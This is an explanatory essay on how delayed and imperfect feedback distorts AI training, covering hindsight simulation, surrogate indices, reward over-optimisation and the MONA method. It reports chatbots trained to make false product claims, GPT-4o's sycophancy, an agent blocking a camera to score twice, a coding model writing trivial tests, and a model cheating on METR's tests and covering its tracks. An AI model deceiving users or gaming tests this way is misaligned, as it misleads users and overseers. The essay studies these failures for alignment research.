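In both cases the customer acts on what the chatbot told her. But the developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's input, so that nothing the chatbot says can change the predicted consequences. In the example, the false answer has a foresight value of gamma^n and a hindsight value of -gamma^n.

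Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then determines whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, and a simulated rater judges the conversation only afterwards. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

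The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot sees three options, each with a price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer has one firm requirement and has to ask the chatbot which options meet it. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations and kept 1,200 further examples for testing.

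The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and -1 if her purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gives a utility of 0.77.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on shopping advice. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the chatbot on new answers, which a reward model scores. DPO uses no reward model and fits the chatbot to a fixed set of comparisons.

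| Training | Satisfaction rating (-1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. A utility of -0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern for restaurants and courses. In one shopping example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight said so, while the one trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did.

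The shopping training also affected how truthful the chatbots were on other tasks. On one question-answering test for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 before training, 0.38 after training on immediate feedback and 0.52 after training with hindsight. On a multiple-choice version, the scores were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, so hindsight training helped little there.

### How long to wait

The discount factor matters again once the rater can see outcomes, because it determines how much of the future she needs to see. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two policies is off by at most

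gamma^(N+1)·(highest reward - lowest reward)/(1 - gamma).

If rewards range over 1 point and gamma = 0.95, observing 100 steps leaves an error of at most 0.11. At gamma = 0.99, the same error bound requires about 675 steps. A system meant to serve patient people therefore needs much later feedback or much longer simulations.

This bound assumes that the consequences shown are the real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model still helps, because the chatbot cannot distort it. In one test, they replaced the large world model with Llama-2-7B itself, and true utility after PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above -0.71.

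I find the argument convincing about deception, but a fixed error can also cause harm. If the world model always treated unspecified features as present, the chatbot would learn to recommend options with unspecified features, and it could do so without trying to influence anyone's beliefs.

### Hindsight with real customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained by DPO with immediate feedback and the other with simulated hindsight. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to return the item.

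| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most important for developers. People couldn't tell the chatbots apart when rating them immediately, so more immediate ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them.

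The study is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond simulated customers, but it tested an easy case. Participants learned the "outcome", a fact from a product table, within minutes, and none of them had spent their own money. They chose their questions from a short menu and received pre-generated answers. The outcome of advice about a career or a marriage can't be looked up in a table, so a world model would have to predict it.

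The evidence that the simulated rater agrees with people is weaker. In ten shopping scenarios, Llama-3.1-70B always chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people. But a model that agreed with the majority in only 74 percent of all scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in 20. A majority vote also hides any disagreement between people about the same outcome.

Even with hindsight, a rater may also not know about the alternatives. In the main experiments, the rater learned only about the item the customer had bought. In one failure that Liang and colleagues show, the chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher without mentioning a suitable one for $770. The purchase has a true utility of 0.81, but the customer sees only that her dishwasher meets the requirement and has no reason to complain. The researchers also tried showing the rater every option's features, which would expose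 the omission, but outside a simulation people rarely find out how a different choice would have turned out.

### Scoring a whole conversation

Some consequences arrive before the conversation ends, so developers can capture them by scoring the whole conversation instead of each reply. Suppose a user asks for an article about optimism. A judge who sees only the next reply gives a complete draft 0.7 and a question about the intended tone 0.4. But the finished article usually scores 0.8 if the chatbot asks first and 0.6 if it drafts immediately. Asking is better in this case, but rewarding each reply separately trains the chatbot not to ask.

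Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success - length penalty + judge's rating).

Task success depends on the final result, such as whether the code works. The length penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write, and is capped at 1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and a language model rates the user's experience. Because the whole conversation gets one score, a chatbot can't raise its total by spreading its help over more replies, which was a risk with the per-reply scores in the previous section.

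They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model when simply instructed to ask useful questions. The results for one of their training methods, an online form of DPO, were:

| Task | Success, instructed | Success, trained | Interactivity, instructed | Interactivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62 | 92 |
| Writing code | 11.0 | 13.0 | 34 | 52 |
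| Solving maths problems | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46 | 60 |

Success means similarity to a target article for documents and the percentage solved for the other tasks. Interactivity rose much more than success, which isn't surprising because the training reward includes a rating of interactivity. The better evidence is a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and people spent 10.4 percent less time.

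Wu and colleagues simulate only a few turns ahead to save computation. Results generally improved as they simulated more turns, up to the maximum of three they tried. But the window moves forward with the conversation. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent whose window moves this way waits forever for a slightly larger reward. A chatbot could likewise keep asking one more question, though the length penalty discourages this.

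Everything here also depends on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant on whole-conversation rewards, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants.

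| Comparison | Win rate with real people |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained with role-played users | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

The assistant trained with role-played users earned higher rewards in training, but real people liked it no better than before. Suh and colleagues explain that role-played users are too cooperative and predictable, whereas people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. On a separate benchmark, giving the role-players personalities such as impatience helped, but not as much as fine-tuning on real conversations. Using a larger model helped when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was role-playing. The difference was biggest for open-ended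 work such as creative writing and negligible for maths and coding.

Training with role-played users can produce gains with real people, as Wu and colleagues found. They tested document writing, one of the tasks they had trained on, while Suh and colleagues trained for open-ended conversation. RLHS also relies on a role-playing model, and people in its human study could only choose questions from a menu, so the study didn't test whether the chatbot could handle less predictable customers.

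Rewards based on a whole conversation still leave out what happens after it ends. They can train a chatbot to ask which television a customer needs, but the customer gives her final rating before the television arrives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users instead of being honest with them. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

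OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

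Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But the measures were thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are also short-term. Behaviour that training has exaggerated will tend to pass a test that uses the same kind of feedback as the training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

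The episode fits the mechanism that Liang and colleagues describe, but it is weaker evidence than their experiment. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures. Several changes happened at once, so later feedback alone might not have prevented the problem. Short-term approval may also have been only part of what went wrong, since a careful rater can recognise flattery without waiting for an outcome.

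Other companies' models are sycophantic too. In 2026 Anthropic published figures, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Advice on these two subjects is especially hard for users to check when they receive it.

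As a remedy, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction, and a company that updates its model every few months can't wait a year for each rating.

### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Economists and medical researchers have the same difficulty. A job-training programme is supposed to raise earnings for decades, and a cancer drug is supposed to prolong life, but someone has to decide about them sooner. They often use a surrogate, an early measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction:

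surrogate index = average long-term outcome among people with the same early signals and the same background.

The researcher estimates this average from older records, which contain both the signals and the eventual outcome. She then runs a short experiment and compares the average index of people who received the change with that of people who didn't. The difference estimates the long-term effect if three conditions hold:

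- *Unconfoundedness.* In the experiment, who receives the change is random, or depends only on recorded background.
- *Surrogacy.* The change affects the outcome only through the signals. Once we know a person's signals and background, knowing whether she received the change tells us nothing more about her outcome.
- *Comparability.* The same signals and background predict the same outcomes in the older records as in the experiment.

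In reinforcement learning terms, the index is a value function, like the estimates used in bootstrapping. Those estimates work only if the state contains everything relevant to the future, and the surrogacy and comparability assumptions require the same of the signals.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California with nine years of known results. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site and predicted them with records from three others. Using employment, earnings and benefits data from only the first six quarters, the index gave an estimate close to the true nine-year effect on employment. Its standard error was 35 percent smaller than that of the estimate from the real outcomes, because the index leaves out chance events that happen later.

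This test evaluated a finished programme that nobody had designed to raise the index. Training a system with the index as its reward can itself make surrogacy fail. Suppose a chatbot company wants to keep its subscribers for at least six months. In its records, 80 percent of new users who came back within a week were still subscribers six months later, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. If half of new users come back within a week, the index is 0.5·80 + 0.5·30 = 55 percent.

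Now suppose the company can either improve the answers or send every user a reminder. Better answers bring back an additional 10 percent of all users, who are as loyal as the others who return. Reminders bring back 90 percent of users. But people who return only because of a reminder are no more likely to stay than before, and one in ten of the users who would have stayed cancel because the reminders annoy them.

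| System | Come back within a week | Subscribers predicted by the index | Real subscribers after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Better answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reminders | 90% | 75% | 49.5% |

A system trained on the index will send reminders and lose subscribers. With reminders, only 52 percent of the users who come back stay, instead of 80 percent. So even when we know that a user came back, knowing whether she received reminders helps predict whether she will stay. The surrogacy assumption rules this out.

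The company might refit the index once it has six months of data on reminders. The new index is 52 percent for users who come back and 27 percent for those who don't, and it correctly gives 49.5 percent for the reminder system. But it gives only 0.6·52 + 0.4·27 = 42 percent for the system with better answers, which would actually keep 60 percent, so the company would go on sending reminders. An index fitted to data from one system can mislead when applied to another, much as a learned reward can when the system plans with a different discount factor.

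Using more signals makes this harder to exploit. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that people click on without any interest in the product. Clicks alone would make it look successful. Adding time spent on the seller's website would make the measure less misleading, though an optimiser can still learn to raise both.

A hidden common cause can bias the index even if the change works only through the signals. People with a lot of free time watch more videos and also keep their subscriptions longer. A change that makes people watch more doesn't give them free time, so the index overestimates the benefit of the change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that engagement can then rise while retention falls, which is called the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops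 a method for dealing with such hidden causes, but the method can't help if the optimiser changes what the signals mean.

### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have years of experience with this problem, since they mostly run short experiments but care about whether users stay. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop, including that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that in 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 percent of the time. It concludes that testing more ideas quickly is probably worth the lost reliability.

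The exceptions are mostly about the quality of content, which is also where an optimiser for engagement is likely to do harm. Sigerson and colleagues list several:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar content for some users | about 0.4% more posts seen after a month | less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | less time spent | more time spent after a year |
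| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | more watch time after three months |
| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | more effort spent refining searches | users came back less often |

In all four cases, a system rewarded for early activity would have made the wrong choice. The experts think published examples make such reversals look more common than they are, because surprising results are more interesting. But systematic evidence is scarce, and two months at Netflix is short compared with the two years it took to see the full effect at Facebook.

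A short experiment can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week experiment captures only about 15 percent of it. A discount factor can't correct for this, because the other 85 percent appears after the experiment ends.

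Rewarding a prediction of the later outcome can work better than rewarding early results directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing policy, but one trained on a surrogate index, which predicts 18-month revenue from early results, did. The surrogate-index policy also did about as well as one trained on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the test had little power to detect a difference.

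These results are encouraging for choosing between a few versions that people have designed, but less so for training, where an algorithm makes thousands of small changes, each chosen to raise the predicted outcome. For example, the experts at the workshop noted that if activity after seven days has predicted activity after 60, a team can break that relationship by sending a notification every seven days. They also found that an index fitted to experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking.

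### Keeping some real outcomes

Developers should therefore measure real long-term outcomes for at least some users. In the reminder example, the company could randomly assign a small group to each system and count how many still subscribe after six months. This is slow, but it would show that better answers keep more subscribers. Sigerson and colleagues work for companies with good reason to want a shortcut, yet they conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few such experiments can show whether an index still works. An index that passes is useful for choosing between finished versions, but I would be more cautious about training on it directly.

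The choice of outcome matters as much as the delay. Retention is easy to record, but someone may keep returning to a chatbot that makes her lonelier. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that promote well-being, argues that training replaces such hard-to-observe goals with frequent signals such as engagement, and that models then become very good at maximizing those signals. Measuring engagement over a longer period would not solve this problem.

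One alternative is to ask people again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting preferences over a longer period, because people's judgments can change once they have acted on an answer. A developer could ask a sample of users after a month whether they took the advice, what happened and whether they would want the same advice again. Their answers would contain information that no immediate rating can, but would need careful weighting, because some users won't reply and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry.

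Records can also omit the consequences of a system's actions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that run simulated businesses, gives the example of a shop that runs out of stock. The sales log doesn't show the customers who left with nothing, so demand looks lower than it was, and an agent that relies on the log may order too little again. Developers who reward delayed outcomes need to look for such gaps. They also need to review how the system achieved its results, because feedback based on outcomes can reward multi-step strategies that no rater would have approved.

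## How optimisation exploits reward errors over long horizons

The learned reward function will be wrong in places, however carefully developers collect feedback. The damage depends on how large the errors are and on how hard and how far ahead the system optimises.

### A bound on the damage

Suppose the learned reward for every step is within e of the true reward. The learned return of any policy then differs from its true return by at most e + gamma·e + gamma^2·e + … = e/(1 - gamma).

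The policy with the highest learned return may look better than it is by this amount, and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount. In the worst case the two errors add up, so a system that follows the learned reward can lose up to

2e/(1 - gamma).

The limit is 20e at gamma = 0.9 and 200e at gamma = 0.99. For a task of T steps without discounting, it is 2eT.

In a hypothetical example that comes close to the limit, an agent picks one of two jobs and repeats it forever, and the learned reward is off by 0.1 for both.

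| Job | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Sloppy | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The agent picks the sloppy job and loses 0.19 points per step. The total loss is 1.9 points at gamma = 0.9 and 19 at gamma = 0.99, against limits of 2 and 20. But the careful job is also worth ten times as much at the higher gamma, so the agent loses 19 percent of the possible return in both cases. A longer horizon matters more when it changes which behaviour scores best.

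### Why a small average error guarantees little

The bound helps only if e covers every step, including steps in situations nobody has examined. Training reduces only the average error on the examples developers collected.

Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 typical responses correctly and overrates the other one by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points, which would look excellent in a test, but its largest error, e, is 10. In best-of-n sampling, a developer has a language model write n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If 10 extra points are enough to beat any correctly scored response, the developer keeps an overrated response whenever the n responses include one.

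| Responses to choose from | Chance of keeping an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% |

Reinforcement learning searches more gradually but has the same effect. In a task with many steps, it can also lead the system into unusual situations where the reward model is less accurate.

More data reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues. As the number of comparisons grows, the standard estimate of the rewards converges on their true values, but a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which gives lower scores where the data are sparse, succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

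### The over-optimisation curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising against imperfect reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, so they could always compute the true score. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those.

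They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For example, a policy that always gives a response it used to give one time in 1,000 has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9.

As optimisation continues, the gold score first rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the gain follows the formula

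R(d) = d·(α - β·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β - 1. The gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and disappears when it is about 150. A developer who watches only the learned score can miss the decline.

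Many developers add a KL divergence penalty to the reward as a safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the learned score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Reinforcement learning also diverged further than best-of-n before its gold score peaked, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

The same curve appears when developers train on comparisons without a separate reward model, as in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments as the true score and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline.

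These studies left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m random draws from a bell curve is about σ·√(2·log m) above average. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. Beyond that point, a larger K cannot raise the limit.

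To test this, they had a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. The exact formula is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, though the square root fitted better for the two larger models.

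Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they fall. Extra optimisation never hurts with the ideal reward estimate in the proof, so the decline must come from reward models that make worse use of the data than they could.

The discussion so far concerns single responses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument about long tasks in which rewards depend only on outcomes, where an outcome can be everything an agent observes over its lifetime. It compares a robot with random, untrained controls to a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function. The untrained robot falls over and stays there, while the superintelligent one may rearrange the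 world into something nobody wants.

Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed outcome-based reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes instead, much like stopping at the peak of the over-optimisation curve. The argument assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal competently is far worse than acting at random, which seems plausible for a very powerful system. It is harder to say how much information is enough in practice, and therefore how close current systems are to the danger.

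### How the discount factor can switch a hack on

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking in Camera Dropbox, a small grid game where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

Suppose, in an invented version, that the honest agent scores 1 point at step 4, and the hack scores 1 point at step 10 and another at step 16. The hack has the higher return when

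gamma^10 + gamma^16 > gamma^4.

Dividing by gamma^4 gives gamma^6 + gamma^12 > 1. This holds when gamma^6 is above 0.618, which means gamma is above about 0.923. The table's last column subtracts a point for the second box, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they score what they really want.

| gamma | Honest work | Hack, as rewarded | Hack, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
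| 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.05 |

The reward function has the same error in every row. The best policy does the job at gamma = 0.92 but blocks the camera at 0.93. A developer who raises gamma slightly to improve performance on long tasks could therefore see a sudden change in behaviour. The loss at 0.93 is 0.58 points, far below the general bound of 57, because the reward is wrong at only one step.

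Lowering gamma to 0.92 stops the hack, but it would also stop a non-hacking agent from making two useful deliveries at steps 10 and 16. The discount factor depends only on when rewards arrive, so it cannot distinguish delayed rewards gained by hacking from those earned by useful work.

Current models exploit scoring systems in long tasks. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the evaluation before publication. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR then estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

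According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR regards none of the estimates as reliable.

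These results don't show that planning far ahead causes the cheating. METR's time horizon measures task length and is unrelated to a discount factor. Reading a hidden solution may take only one step, and METR didn't compare models trained with different horizons. Testing the effect of the horizon requires changing it while keeping the rewards the same.

### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran this comparison. Their method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

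reward(s, a) + expected discounted sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second part with a judgment by an overseer:

reward(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent gets it immediately and ignores all later rewards, as if gamma were 0. It can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can understand how each step helps.

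In the camera game, the overseer approves when the agent pushes a box towards the hole. She sees no use in pushing a box in front of the camera, so the move earns nothing. The two points it would eventually bring don't count either, because they arrive later. The method's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the move as the start of a hack.

With good approval, an agent that looks only one step ahead need not perform worse, because the approval already accounts for later rewards, as the advantages described earlier do. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

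### The coding experiment

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, had to solve Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing a program to pass them. For the first step, another language model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. For the second step, the reward was the share of these tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code.

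Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced writing tests that were easy to pass, whereas MONA trained each step only on its own reward.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and was slightly shorter than a program that sorts. Later in training, it wrote programs that always returned the same constant. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model kept improving on those tests throughout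 training.

This is good evidence that passing rewards back from the second step caused the hack, because the researchers changed nothing else. It doesn't show that MONA taught the model to write thorough tests, since the first reward didn't favour good coverage either. Ten copies of a trivial test get full marks for correctness. The MONA model presumably kept testing properly because it had started out that way and was not rewarded for stopping. The researchers had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and they note that this may have affected what it learned.

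### Horizon and approval in the camera game

Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon more finely in the camera game. The game had a 4 × 4 grid, two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. For the approval, they calculated each situation's value to an agent that does the job honestly, then added random noise to simulate a less reliable overseer. They computed the agent's behaviour for horizons from one step to the full 50.

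With exact approval, the agent did the job without hacking at a horizon of one step, and hacked more often as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to do the job at all. A somewhat longer horizon let them use the real rewards to correct for the overseer's mistakes, and over some range of horizons they did well without hacking. At long horizons they hacked, as they did with exact approval.

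The agent hacked more with very noisy approval than with no approval at all, though without approval it needed a longer horizon to solve the task. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The harder the hack was to carry out, the longer the horizon could safely be. Developers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

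The results were similar for neural networks trained with PPO (ten runs per method). In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released.

| Training | Hacked | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA training to a policy that always hacked, and the policy learned to do the work honestly instead. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep the agent from discovering one. But exact approval comes from a policy that already solves the task perfectly, and no real overseer would have such a policy.

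### What a short horizon costs

The most obvious drawback of having an overseer judge each action by her own understanding is worse performance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Such an overseer would probably have discouraged it. In Go, this would only hurt performance, because the reward for winning is exactly right. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a better way to do the task or a way to exploit an error in the reward.

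Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of performance and do not recommend MONA for today's systems. As long as developers can still detect hacks, they can monitor the system and correct the reward. A sceptic might add that if developers cannot see the hacks, they have no evidence that preventing them is worth the lost performance. Farquhar and colleagues would use MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, since the behaviour the monitor misses survives. This is a reasonable case for high-stakes uses, but it is still unknown how much performance MONA loses in realistic tasks.

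Single-step hacks also remain possible. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognises the tests and returns the stored answers. Flattering a user also takes only one step. Developers partly choose what counts as one step. If an agent submits an entire software project at once, a complicated hack can fit inside a single step, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

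A short horizon can also encourage some bad behaviour, because the agent gives little weight to delayed harms. At gamma = 0.9, a harm 20 steps away keeps only 12 percent of its weight. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point now and causes 4 points of damage 20 steps later. The damage counts as only 0.49 points, so the agent takes the shortcut. It would avoid the shortcut only if gamma were above about 0.933. But an agent that could also block the camera would avoid doing so only if gamma were below 0.923, so no single discount factor prevents both problems.

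MONA has an advantage over a low gamma here, because the overseer can disapprove of the shortcut if she foresees the damage. If she doesn't foresee it, the agent has no other reason to avoid the shortcut.

Farquhar and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the agent counts real rewards for the next M steps and relies on approval after that. Shortening M usually makes hacking less likely, but this is not guaranteed. In one task they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. An agent might also carry out the first half of a hack only because that half earns reward by itself, and then be close enough to the end to plan the rest. MONA also does not remove a tendency to hack that the model acquired elsewhere.

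Preventing hacks is also a separate benefit from the reduced overfitting that Xu and colleagues got from short horizons, because a reward function can generalise perfectly to new situations and still reward the wrong thing.

### Foresight or hindsight

MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' advice to show raters the outcome before they judge, so that a chatbot can't sway their forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses a single-step problem and can bring back multi-step hacks.

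They have some evidence for this from a two-step task. A frozen copy of the model completed the second step, and they used the result as the approval for the first. The agent learned to nudge the copy towards results that scored well, so multi-step hacking returned even though the agent was still optimising only one step at a time.

Two of the examples so far show why each side has a point.

| Rating based on | False claim about a television | Blocking the camera |
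|---|---|---|
| A forecast | high, because the customer believes the claim | low, because the overseer sees no use in the move |
| The recorded outcome | low, because the television lacks the feature | high, because the score shows two deliveries |

The customer's forecast fails because she based it on information from the chatbot. MONA would not help her, since the chatbot's lie takes only one step. In the camera game, the recorded outcome fails because the agent tampered with the record. Showing the overseer that record after the game would make her rating worse.

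Developers should therefore ask which evidence the system can influence. A chatbot that recommends televisions can't change the product table, so hindsight is the better choice. A coding agent that writes its own tests can change the evidence of its success, so developers should judge its steps by foresight or check the results with tests it has never touched. Many systems can influence both kinds of evidence. A financial adviser, for instance, can make a client too optimistic and also choose investments whose losses take years to appear.

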